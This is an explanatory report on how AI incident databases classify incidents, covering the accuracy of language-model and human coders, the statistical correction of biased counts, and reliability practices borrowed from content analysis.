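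An earlier test, reported in *Advancing AI Incidents Classification* (Chen, Do and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. Two experts scored classifications without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had made them. GPT-4 averaged 7.73 out of 10 and people averaged 7.17. But the scores cover 11 incidents for GPT-4 and nine for people, so GPT-4 may have had easier cases. The human classifications also drew criticism for typing errors, which are a poor measure of judgement.

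### Risk levels that training did not fix

RiskNet provides a larger test of EU risk level, with about 457 incidents. Zhang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, an openly available model, on 80% of their labelled incidents and tested both on the rest. The table shows how often the smaller one, Qwen3-14B, matched the experts' final labels.

| Question | Instructions only | After training |
|---|---|---|
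| Who or what caused the harm? | 65% | 80% |
| Was it intentional? | 71% | 78% |
| When did it arise? | 93% | 94% |
| EU risk level | 51% | 54% |

Training greatly improved the answers about cause but hardly changed those about risk level. The larger model's accuracy on risk level fell from 53% to 51% after training. Across all the models and methods the team tested, accuracy on risk level ranged from 50% to 54%.

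Training on more than 1,800 examples helped less than expected, possibly because the expert labels were inconsistent, the news summaries lacked the necessary facts, or both. The EU tiers depend largely on what a system is for, while news reports concentrate on what went wrong, and the two may not match. For example, a chatbot that seems harmless can contribute to a death, and a hiring tool in the high-risk tier can make a trivial error. Larger models might also have learned more from the same examples.

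Zhang and colleagues used the trained Qwen3-14B to classify all 54,386 incidents. If its accuracy is the same on the full collection, experts would have chosen a different risk level for nearly half of them. The tracker has also published risk levels. An older page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative listed 3% of incidents in the "unacceptable" tier and 35% in "high risk". A different model produced those percentages, but the pilot's results on risk level are a reason to treat them as rough.

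High accuracy can also be misleading. Qwen3-14B classified timing correctly 94% of the time, but its F1 score was only 0.34. F1 falls when a model misses cases that belong in a category or adds cases that don't. The low score suggests that the model nearly always answered "after deployment" and missed most exceptions. On subdomains, its accuracy before training was 86% and its F1 score was 0.08. That accuracy figure counts every subdomain that both the model and the experts left out as a correct answer.

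### The security categories that models confused

Lambros and Wilson used three models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) to sort 6,639 incidents into OWASP's categories of security risk. Each model read each incident separately and cast one vote. The researchers then estimated precision, the share of incidents assigned to a category that actually belong there.

| Category | Precision | What the models confused it with |
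|---|---|---|
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (attacks on the databases that AI systems search by meaning) | 13% | Data and model poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful data |
| Hidden context exposure (revealing a system's hidden instructions) | 31% | Prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides those instructions |
| Cross-modal safety bypass (using images, video or sound to get past safeguards) | 44% | Misinformation, and the use of language models as weapons |

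The models could recognise some categories well, with 93% precision for prompt injection. But an attacker may expose a system's hidden instructions to write a better injection, and the incident then belongs in both categories. A fake political video can belong in all three categories in the last row. More votes would not settle such cases, because more than one label is correct.

These precision figures warrant caution because only one reviewer made the human judgements and none of the precision checks covered the incidents from AIAAIC. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the classifier that produced its counts could return "out of scope", so it is unclear which labels the figures describe.

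For part of the work, the reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents from the text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. The first label differed from the models' consensus for 75% of incidents, or about 900. The final label differed for only 553, so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer at least 347 times. Some of these changes probably corrected mistakes, and others may have been deference to the models.

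Measured agreement depends heavily on which labels the models are compared with. The models' consensus matched 25% of the reviewer's first labels and 54% of the final ones. The 1,200 incidents included some on which the models had disagreed, so neither figure necessarily applies to the whole collection. On a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, compiled by a different OWASP group, the classification matched only 26% of the existing labels.

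### Mistakes that models share

Taking a vote among three different models is safer than running one model three times, but only if the models make different mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and the models in a vote usually receive the same prompt and incident description. If the description of an incident involving a car doesn't mention that a person was steering, all three models may blame the AI.

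When language models share mistakes, they can agree more often even though their unanimous answers are less likely to be right. Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they all agree on 52% of questions, and 98% of those unanimous answers are right. Now suppose all three get the same 10% of questions wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. If each model is still right 80% of the time overall, they all agree on 73% of questions, but only 86% of those answers are right.

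Models share mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different developers. Better models may therefore make fewer errors, while voting among them removes a smaller share of those errors.

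*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. Models judging other models' answers tended to favour those similar to themselves. This is a reason for caution about the extraction check in the study of incident responses, even though the judge model and the model it checked came from different companies.

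These studies did not use incident reports, so the amount of overlap could be different for those. Researchers could measure this with the OWASP data, because Lambros and Wilson published the three models' votes along with the reviewer's first and final labels. This would mean counting how often all three models chose the same wrong category, preferably using labels from a second person who had not seen the votes.

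Models can make the same mistake, so a team that sends its human coders only the incidents on which models disagree will leave every unanimous mistake in the database. The coders should also label a random sample of the unanimous cases, without seeing the models' answers. The team can then use that sample to correct the totals statistically.

### How the OECD monitor labels incidents

The OECD monitor also uses voting, counting each news article's label as a vote. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service first groups articles about the same event. GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and GPT-4o uses a summary to classify the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The two models then repeat the process using the content of each article, and the event takes the most common label. Finally, o3-mini uses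 three articles to add details such as the type of harm, its severity and who was affected. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and may have changed the models since.

The votes are not independent, because the same models classify every article and news outlets often repeat one another. Majority voting can also produce the wrong label. If one article reports an injury and two others discuss only the danger, the monitor will label the event a hazard even though someone was hurt. It might be better to check whether any credible article reports harm.

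Timing can also cause errors. The monitor records severity when it adds an event, so if an injured person dies a week later, the entry may still describe an injury. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to end up in a separate entry.

The OECD's account of its method includes no figures for accuracy or agreement with human coders. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) provides a partial outside check by examining 600 US incidents that the monitor had labelled as affecting workers. The label covered both people whose jobs AI might replace and engineers under pressure to build it. The monitor classed 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. However, Ledford did not recode the incidents, and the data came from August 2024, when the OECD still used older machine-learning methods. The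 study shows that "workers" is an ambiguous category, but it does not measure how accurate the current labels are.

An independent check would need to include events that the monitor discards. The monitor analyses about 1,000 events a day and accepts around ten, although the OECD elsewhere says it accepts 30. If the models wrongly rejected 1% of the discarded events, the monitor would miss about ten incidents or hazards a day, as many as it accepts by the lower figure. At that rate, two people who independently read the same 300 randomly chosen discarded events would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake.

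## How coding errors distort counts and trends

A coder can miss incidents that belong in a category and include others that don't. Sensitivity is the share of incidents belonging in the category that the coder puts there. Specificity is the share of all other incidents that the coder leaves out.

### How two error rates produce a wrong total

Suppose 100 of 1,000 incidents involve fraud, and a coder has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The coder finds 80 of the 100 fraud incidents but also labels 90 of the other 900 as fraud. The database then reports 170 fraud incidents, or 17%, and more than half of them are mistakes. If p is the true share, the general formula is:

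observed share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the true share doubles from 10% to 20%, the observed share rises only from 17% to 24%. Constant error rates multiply every difference between years by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. They distort the proportional change even more, since a doubling looks like a 41% increase.

A change in coding error rates can also create a false trend. If the true share of fraud incidents stays at 10% and sensitivity stays at 0.8, but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the observed share rises from 12.5% to 17%. A chart would show fraud's share growing by more than a third, although only the coding had changed.

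*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect coder overstates rare categories and understates common ones. A coder with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 overstates any category whose true share is below one third. Most categories in a long taxonomy are well below that threshold.

For rare categories, specificity matters much more than sensitivity. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the labeling model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of its flags are mistakes.

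### Why kappa does not show the bias

A low kappa means many labels may be wrong, but it does not show whether the category's total is too high, too low or about right. In the table below, three models label the same 1,000 incidents, of which 100 truly belong in the category.

| Model | Correctly included | Missed | Wrongly included | Total reported | Kappa against the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
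| A | 60 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 0.56 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 124 | 224 | 0.56 |
| C | 41 | 59 | 0 | 41 | 0.56 |

Model A reports the right total because the 40 incidents it wrongly includes offset the 40 it leaves out. Model B more than doubles the true total, and model C misses more than half of it.

Published kappas usually compare two coders, either of whom may be wrong, so they reveal little about bias. If one coder reports 60 incidents and the other 40, kappa cannot show which total is closer to the truth. To find out, researchers need trusted labels for a sample of the incidents.

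### When the coder, model or taxonomy changes

A break in series is a jump in the figures caused by a change in measurement, such as new staff, a new model, a reworded prompt or a revised definition. If the MIT tracker switched to a model with lower specificity and used it only for new incidents, rare categories would appear to grow from that date. Relabelling the whole database with the new model would remove the jump but would also change figures that people had already quoted.

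A change of taxonomy, such as a wider definition of discrimination, can cause a break in a trend even if every label is correct. Coders then have to apply the new definition to the old incidents before anyone can compare counts across years.

Dobi and colleagues use the same model version where possible, record which prompt produced each label and periodically relabel older content. If the measured rate jumps, they relabel the same sample and have experts check the most influential items before accepting the change as real. The maintainers of an incident database could also label the same few hundred incidents with both the old and new models and publish both totals.

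An unchanged model can become less accurate as the incidents change. For example, a model that classifies car crashes well may often misclassify deepfake scams. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar problem when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with a single set of error rates, one comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Researchers who correct a trend in AI incidents should therefore estimate error rates separately for each year.

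### Which published trends are robust

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Putting incidents in the wrong category cannot affect these totals. Mistakes about what counts as an incident could, but if the 2024 figure is right, they would account for the whole rise only if editors wrongly included more than a third of the 2025 incidents. The number of recorded incidents almost certainly grew, though this doesn't show that more incidents occurred.

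Growth in the OECD monitor is less certain. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, but the monitor can list one event several times. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found eight matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024, so counts from before and after that date can be reliably compared only if it relabelled the older entries.

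Some of the MIT tracker's claims about categories are stronger than others. An older version of the tracker, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those in 2025. If the true share in 2025 was still 35%, the model classifying the incidents must have wrongly attributed at least a third of that year's other incidents to malicious actors. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain so many errors.

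Systematic mislabelling could explain part of the rise in "malicious actors" incidents. If the model put political deepfakes in that category when they belonged under "misinformation", an increase in deepfakes would inflate the "malicious actors" count. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its size.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that the share of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021. Models often misclassify intent, but the direction of this trend is probably right too. If their error rates stayed constant, the published rise would understate the true one.

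The tracker shows a falling share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness, but the number of these incidents may not be falling. When the yearly total grows from 233 to 362 incidents, the share of a category whose count stays the same falls by 36%.

The weakest claim is that the share of incidents in the EU AI Act's "unacceptable" tier has risen every year since 2022, reaching 4% in 2025. A model with a specificity of 0.96 would put 4% of incidents in that tier even if none belonged there. With a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.5, an observed share of 4% would mean a true share of about 6%. In a year with 362 incidents, the difference between 3% and 4% is only about four labels. Models have also performed poorly in tests of classifying risk level. These figures therefore cannot show whether prohibited uses of AI are becoming more common.

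### Correcting a total with known error rates

Researchers who know a coder's error rates can work backwards to the true share. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the fraud example, this gives (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70, or 10%. But small mistakes in the error rates can change the estimate a lot. It would fall to 3% if a check of the coder's work measured specificity as 0.85 instead of 0.90, and rise to 16% if the check measured it as 0.95.

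The correction becomes unstable when the coder makes many errors, because its denominator (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) approaches zero. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share moves the estimate by five points.

The formula can give a negative share, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero. The correction is also useless when a model flags nothing, because the model might have missed every case or there might have been none to find. This happened in one batch of records in *Catching One in Five* (2026).

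### Combining model labels with a human sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to correct estimates based on a model's labels without estimating the two error rates separately. The model labels the whole collection, and researchers use human labels on a random sample to measure how far off the model's labels are. Suppose a model labels 17% of a database as fraud. People check 200 random incidents and find 20 frauds (10%), while the model labelled 34 of them (17%) as fraud. The model's share is seven points too high in the sample, so the researchers subtract seven points from the 17% for the whole database and get 10%.

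This works even if the model is poor, as long as the human labels are right. A later version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. The table shows each method's uncertainty for a database of 1,600 incidents, of which people have labelled 200. The true share and error rates are the same as in the fraud example. The calculation treats the database as a sample from a longer stream of incidents.

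| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.9 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 |

With a model this inaccurate, the first two corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ helps only modestly. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when a collection is large, PPI++ reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly the squared correlation between the model's labels and the true ones, which is about 31% here. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) also notes that improvements from PPI++ are often small or negligible in practice.

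Having people label everything may be simpler for a small database. Researchers using only human labels would need about 200 from each year for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, and the AI Incident Database recorded only 233 incidents in 2024. Sampling is more useful for large collections such as the OECD monitor.

Design-based supervised learning suits more detailed questions, such as whether fraud is more common in some countries after allowing for the year. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use the model's label and other facts about each item to predict its human label, then correct the predictions with a human-labelled sample. Researchers can sample rare categories more heavily. If an incident had a one-in-ten chance of selection, the method multiplies the difference between its human and predicted labels by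 ten. Every incident must have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals computed from uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, 2023) found that communication researchers largely ignored errors from automated coding.

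Neither method is always better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on four collections of text. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on a collection about misinformation it did worse than expert labels alone. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the ten incidents in the MIT pilot are far too few for either.

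Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct, which is doubtful when people often disagree. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a second correction, in which an adjudicator reviews some of the human-labelled items. In the paper's tests, this reduced error by 10–17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels. The adjudicator must see some items on which the coders agreed, because coders can make the same mistake. Incident projects that send only disagreements to an adjudicator would therefore have to change their procedure to use this method.

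### Incidents that never reach the database

Coding errors affect the labels on recorded incidents. Under-reporting keeps other incidents out of the database, and no correction based on a sample from the database can recover them.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If 60% of incidents passed each stage, fewer than 5% would reach the database. Some kinds of harm are also much less likely than others to get through. A fatal crash involving a driverless car is hard to miss, but a credit-scoring system that penalises people in certain postcodes may go unnoticed.

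If the same share of incidents reaches the database every year, the trend can be right even though the totals are too low. But if growing press interest raises that share from 4% to 6%, the count rises by half without any increase in harm.

Counts also rise when more people use AI. The SORT framework, Mengesha and colleagues' rule for specifying what to count, allows for this by including exposure.

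| Part of the question | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Autonomous vehicles |
| Opportunity | What exposes them to harm | Each million miles on US public roads |
| Risk event | What to count | Incidents involving injury or property damage |
| Timeframe | The period | A calendar year |

Researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately. In this example, reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The mileage is uncertain because the team extrapolated it from industry figures. Some crashes may also have more than one report.

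Under the framework, researchers should use official data where they exist and otherwise combine partial sources or ask experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, researchers should give no estimate. Mengesha and colleagues reached no conclusion about AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, partly because no source recorded which breaches involved AI.

Coders can disagree even about a precise question, such as whether a report describes a specified harm from autonomous vehicles. When raters judged this, average kappa was 0.80 between people and 0.51 between a model and a person. Only three people took part, so these figures are rough.

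The team's procedure for searching incident databases also requires at least three full matches in each period before the team reports a trend. The AI Incident Database had only two matches in 2024 for the question about chatbots and self-harm, too few to show a trend under that rule.

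## What communication research offers

Communication researchers have used content analysis for decades to sort newspaper and television reports into categories. Coders label each text according to written rules, and researchers count the labels. *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (Lacy, Watson and colleagues, 2015) quotes a definition that requires the work to be systematic and replicable, so that other people who followed the same rules would get much the same counts.

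News reports of AI incidents suit this method because they are public texts written for general readers, and most cover what happened, who suffered and who was responsible. Researchers separate manifest content, which a text states outright, from latent content, which readers must infer. Coders will probably disagree more often about a company's carelessness, which is usually latent, than about a pedestrian's death, which is usually manifest. Lacy and colleagues do not accept difficulty as a reason for lower standards. They have run several studies in which coders judged whether stories were favourable to their subject, and the reliability coefficients exceeded 0.80.

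Researchers usually use content analysis to learn what a text says, such as what newspapers printed, but people consult incident databases to learn what happened. Coders who classify an incident from an inaccurate article can therefore agree perfectly and still misclassify the incident.

Content analysts have also studied how well keyword searches find relevant reports. In one study that Lacy and colleagues describe, a search of the New York Times for three African countries returned 7,454 stories, but 91% were mainly about something else. Researchers can measure a search's precision (the share of retrieved stories that are relevant) and its recall (the share of relevant stories that it retrieves). If a search for violent crime returns 55 stories with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, the best estimate of the true number of relevant stories is 55 × 0.8 / 0.5, or 88. Results also depend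 on the archive. Two archives of the same newspaper returned 179 and 141 stories about the environment, so changing an incident database's news supplier could raise its count by 27% even if incidents had not become more common.

### The procedure and the reasons for it

A team first decides what counts as one item. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require the items to be independent. If the same scandal appears in a sample five times under different headlines, coders who agree about it once will probably agree all five times, and the reliability coefficient will be based on less evidence than it seems to be.

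Lacy and colleagues treat reliability as a property of the codebook more than of the coders, because anyone who repeats the study will use the same rules with different people. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-analysis program, recommends logically independent questions, each with definitions, examples and mutually exclusive answers. For example, "fraud" and "accident" should not be answers to the same question, because "fraud" describes an act and "accident" describes intent. With an ideal codebook, an analyst could also infer from the labels what they represent.

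Unwritten rules tend to arise during training, when a coder asks about a hard case, the supervisor answers, and nobody adds the answer to the codebook. Krippendorff warns that thorough but undocumented training produces deceptively high agreement, since a new team would not have heard those answers. Hayes and Krippendorff add that coders should be the kind of people another team could also find.

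The coders then try the codebook on a small pilot sample. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, suggest about 30 items, preferably from outside the material the study will use. If agreement is poor, the team revises the rules, trains the coders further and tries again. Discussion is useful at this stage because the pilot is meant to find faults in the codebook.

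A reliability test needs a fresh random sample, because the coders have already discussed the pilot items and may remember the answers, and a hand-picked sample may contain too many easy cases. The coders must also work separately, or the most persuasive one will influence the rest. Lacy and colleagues prefer at least three coders, including one who did not help write the codebook. Three coders make three pairs to compare, which helps the team trace where disagreements come from. Including an outsider shows whether the codebook depends on knowledge that its writers never wrote down.

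The team should calculate agreement separately for each question before anyone discusses the answers. Lovejoy, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Reporting of Reliability in Published Content Analyses*, point out that easy questions, such as the date of a story, can raise the average enough to obscure low reliability on other questions. For example, coefficients of 0.99 for date, 0.97 for country and 0.60 for intent average 0.85.

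If the results are good enough, the coders divide the remaining items among themselves. Only one person then codes each item, so the team has to check that coders still agree with each other and still code the way they did before. Lacy and colleagues advise having coders recode some of their own earlier items after about a month if they code irregularly, and after two months if they code regularly. An incident database keeps growing, so its maintainers would need these checks for as long as it runs.

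### How often researchers have followed it

Communication researchers have often not followed their own procedure. Lombard and colleagues examined 200 content analyses from the 1990s, and Lovejoy and colleagues later examined 581 from three leading journals.

| | Lombard and colleagues | Lovejoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of publication | 1994–1998 | 1985–2010 |
| Articles with a reliability check | 69% | 76% |
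| Of those, articles that gave the number of items checked | 62% | 64% |
| Of those, articles with figures for separate questions | 41% (at least one question) | 27% (every question) |
| Of those, articles that checked a random sample or every item | Not measured | 37% |

Of all 581 articles in the later survey, only 117 (20%) gave a coefficient for every question. Reporting of coefficients improved over the period, but the use of random samples did not. A follow-up survey of 672 articles up to 2014, *Three Decades of Reliability in Communication Content Analyses*, found further improvement overall but slight declines in the most recent years. According to *Mistakes and How to Avoid Mistakes in Using Intercoder Reliability Indices*, researchers publishing in two major journals had misused some coefficients for 30 years, for example by applying them to the wrong number of coders.

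Even the survey by Lombard and colleagues reports reliability coefficients that conflict. Two of its authors coded 128 of the articles, and on whether an article studied radio, Scott's pi was 1.00 but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67. These coefficients should be almost identical when there are two coders and unordered categories. The team used early versions of two programs, so one of them probably miscalculated. Readers can find such errors if researchers publish each coder's original labels.

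Some studies of AI incidents double-coded all their data but published no agreement coefficient, an omission that also has a long history in communication research. That field has a well-tested procedure for assessing agreement between coders, but there is evidence that researchers tend to skip parts of it unless journals require them to follow it.

### An invented database of 1,000 incidents

Suppose three coders must label 1,000 AI incidents by type of harm, severity, intent and whether critical infrastructure was disrupted. They practise on two batches of 30 incidents from another database and revise the codebook after each batch.

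The team then has to choose a sample size. Lombard and colleagues recommend at least 50 items or 10% of the material, and seldom more than 300. Lacy and colleagues reject percentages, because 7% of 500 items is only 35, while 7% of 10,000 is 700, which is probably more than anyone needs. They point instead to a formula that Lacy and Riffe published in 1996:

n = (N × P × Q + (N − 1) × SE²) / (P × Q + (N − 1) × SE²)

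N is the number of items in the database, P is the agreement the team expects, Q is 1 − P, and SE is the standard error the team will accept. An SE of 0.03 gives a margin of about five percentage points. If the team expects 90% agreement, it needs 92 incidents. If it expects 80%, which is closer to what trained coders have achieved with AI incidents, it needs 152. This team chooses 200 to be safe.

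If infrastructure incidents make up 3% of the database, a random sample of 200 incidents will contain only about six of them. Krippendorff recommends sampling rare categories separately, so the team uses a keyword search to find 30 additional likely cases and reports agreement on those separately.

The team reserves 100 of the other 770 incidents for two later checks, with all three coders labelling the same 50 each time. The coders divide the remaining 670 among themselves, and each later recodes 30 of their own. The plan takes 1,750 classifications, compared with 1,000 if one person labelled each incident once and 3,000 if all three labelled everything. The later checks can detect only large changes in agreement. If two coders match on 40 of 50 incidents, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 67% to 89%.

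Before coding starts, the team adopts the limits that Lacy and colleagues suggest. It will publish counts for any question with an alpha above 0.80, label counts as tentative between 0.70 and 0.80, and publish none below 0.70. The random sample gives these results:

| Question | Possible answers | Average agreement between pairs | Alpha | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | 8 | 86% | 0.83 | Publish counts |
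| Severity | 5 levels | 60% | 0.72 | Publish as tentative |
| Infrastructure disrupted | Yes or no | 98% | 0.66 | No counts |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, unclear | 76% | 0.60 | No counts yet |

The severity result depends on counting ratings that are close together as partial agreement. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how news articles portrayed a political candidate's chances, on a scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the ratings into account and 0.48 when it did not.

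Hayes and Krippendorff also calculate the risk that the true alpha is below the minimum. In their example, there was about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70 and a 95% chance below 0.80. A cautious team could therefore require strong evidence that alpha exceeds 0.70, and the invented severity alpha of 0.72 would probably fail that test.

The team should not follow every recommendation in this literature. Lacy and colleagues recommend reporting Gwet's AC1 instead of alpha when agreement is high and alpha is low. AC1 is 0.98 for the infrastructure question, but it is a poor measure of reliability for rare categories. It would be better to have all three coders examine every possible infrastructure incident in the database, since there are few.

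### What to do when alpha is 0.60

The team should first compare alpha for intent across pairs of coders. If alpha is 0.78 between coders A and B but 0.51 between each of them and coder C, then C is probably reading the codebook differently and may need more training. If alpha is near 0.60 for every pair, the definition is more likely to be the problem. The coders can then reread the incidents they disagreed on and revise the rule, perhaps by specifying what evidence of intent a report must contain.

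The coders need to test the revised rule on a new random sample of incidents they have not yet coded, because retesting on the first 200 would partly measure their memory of the discussion. Lacy and colleagues would even bring in new coders to relabel those 200. A small project may not be able to afford new coders, but it still has to relabel the 200 under the revised rule, or the database will contain labels based on two definitions of intent.

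If alpha is still about 0.60, the team could have all three coders judge intent for every incident and take the majority answer. As with repeated model runs, voting would correct many occasional mistakes, but not mistakes that most coders share.

Otherwise the team should leave intent out of its published counts and explain why. Lacy and colleagues want researchers to report the questions they drop, so others can learn from the failure. The labels could still help people search the database, with a warning that another coder might have chosen differently.

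### Settling disagreements by discussion or by chance

The three coders will have disagreed on many of the 200 incidents, and the database needs one label for each. Lombard and colleagues list four acceptable methods: a random choice between the coders' answers, a majority vote, an expert's decision, or discussion. Lacy and colleagues favour random choice, because an expert or a forceful coder could push the labels in one direction, while random errors are less likely to bias the results.

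Beher, Treml and Wintle (2025), in *Group discussions improve reliability and validity of rated categories*, make a good case for having raters discuss their answers. Five people independently answered 23 questions about each of 21 papers on nature conservation, then met to compare their answers. Mistakes, such as overlooking information in the text, caused more disagreements than differences of interpretation or unclear categories did. Discussion resolved most of the differences. At first, discussing one paper took more than three hours, but circulating a list of disagreements beforehand cut this to about an hour per paper.

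Some of that new agreement may have come from social pressure. The person who led the discussions had designed the study and was also one of the five coders, and the other four were students paid by the project. However, the team reminded the coders that they didn't have to agree and asked them to support their answers with evidence from the text.

For a public database, discussion seems a better way to resolve coders' disagreements than random choice. If one coder noticed a death in the twelfth paragraph and another missed it, a random choice between their answers could leave the error in the record. The team should still calculate agreement from the answers coders gave before the discussion, as Jiao and colleagues did for incidents involving children, and keep those answers on file. The coefficient from before the discussion also describes most of the database better, because the 670 incidents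 that only one coder labelled are never discussed.

### Research that does not need a coefficient

Some researchers object to agreement coefficients altogether. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) examined how researchers who study computer use deal with reliability, and what it means for methods such as grounded theory, in which researchers develop a theory while they read their material. Only about one in nine of the qualitative papers they reviewed from 2016 to 2018 measured agreement between coders.

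The argument against measuring agreement in interpretive research is that researchers use categories to develop their ideas. A researcher might read interviews with people whom a benefits algorithm had wrongly accused, notice that many blamed themselves, and reread the interviews with that idea in mind. Someone who knew less about the subject might not notice this. Forcing the two to agree could leave only the obvious categories, and a high agreement coefficient would not make the interpretation more perceptive.

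This argument is sound for studies that aim to explain how a harm happened or what it was like. It doesn't apply when such a study reports that 40% of the victims blamed themselves, because readers will assume that someone else could have counted them and got a similar number. Nearly everything that incident databases publish is this kind of claim.

Qualitative researchers also show that their work is careful in other ways, such as describing how their own background may have influenced it. *Performing Rigor* (2026), which draws on 919 publications that cite McDonald and colleagues, warns that such statements can become a routine that reveals little about how the researchers reached their interpretation. Reporting a coefficient carries the same risk. An alpha of 0.85 can come from a careful test or from two friends who coded the 30 easiest cases together, so readers need the details of the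 procedure as much as the number.

### Disagreement that reflects people's values

Another objection is that disagreement can itself be a finding. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) around this idea. For one part of the dataset, more than 100 people in the United States each judged whether the same 350 chatbot conversations were safe. The dataset includes every answer, along with each person's age group, gender and ethnicity, so researchers can see whether people disagreed about a conversation and whether they split along demographic lines, which a single majority label would hide.

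Rastogi and colleagues (2024) later extended this approach to images, collecting judgements of about 1,000 AI-generated images from 630 people in 30 demographic groups. The groups differed significantly in how severe they considered the harms, and their answers differed substantially from those of trained experts. If the same is true of AI incidents, a severity scale that three similar coders apply consistently could still misrepresent how most people see the harm.

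Content analysis can partly accommodate this view. Krippendorff says that a project needs enough coders to reflect the variety of people who will rely on its data, and that two may be too few. But in the conservation study, much of the disagreement came from people missing something in the text, not from differing values. To tell the difference, researchers can show coders the relevant passage and ask again. If a coder changes the answer, the first one was probably a mistake. If people keep their answers and the split follows age or background, it probably reflects their values. Large panels make sense for judging severity and psychological harm, but they would add little when coders only need to decide whether a report mentions a death.

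Published counts need a stable rule for rating incidents, even when differing opinions deserve respect. Suppose 60% of people would rate the severity of a wrongful arrest caused by a mistranslated greeting as 2, and 40% would rate it as 4. If one coder labels each incident, a change of staff could turn 100 similar arrests from minor incidents into severe ones, which would make the resulting chart hard to interpret.

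A database could combine the two approaches by publishing the full spread of ratings and counting an incident as severe only if at least half of a fixed panel rated it 4 or above. The panel would need a similar mix of people every year. If 100 people rated all 1,000 incidents, they would produce 100,000 ratings, but rating a random sample of 100 incidents would take only 10,000 and show which kinds of harm divide people most.

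### What AIID requires of a new taxonomy

The AI Incident Database (AIID) issued a policy in May 2025 with seven principles for deciding which new taxonomies to host. Contributors should have relevant expertise, document how they developed their categories, and choose a reasonable number of them. Their definitions should be specific enough to apply to AIID's incidents and clear enough to resolve disputes. AIID strongly encourages written guidance or examples and strongly prefers peer review or academic validation. It also prefers contributors who will maintain the taxonomy and keep classifying new incidents.
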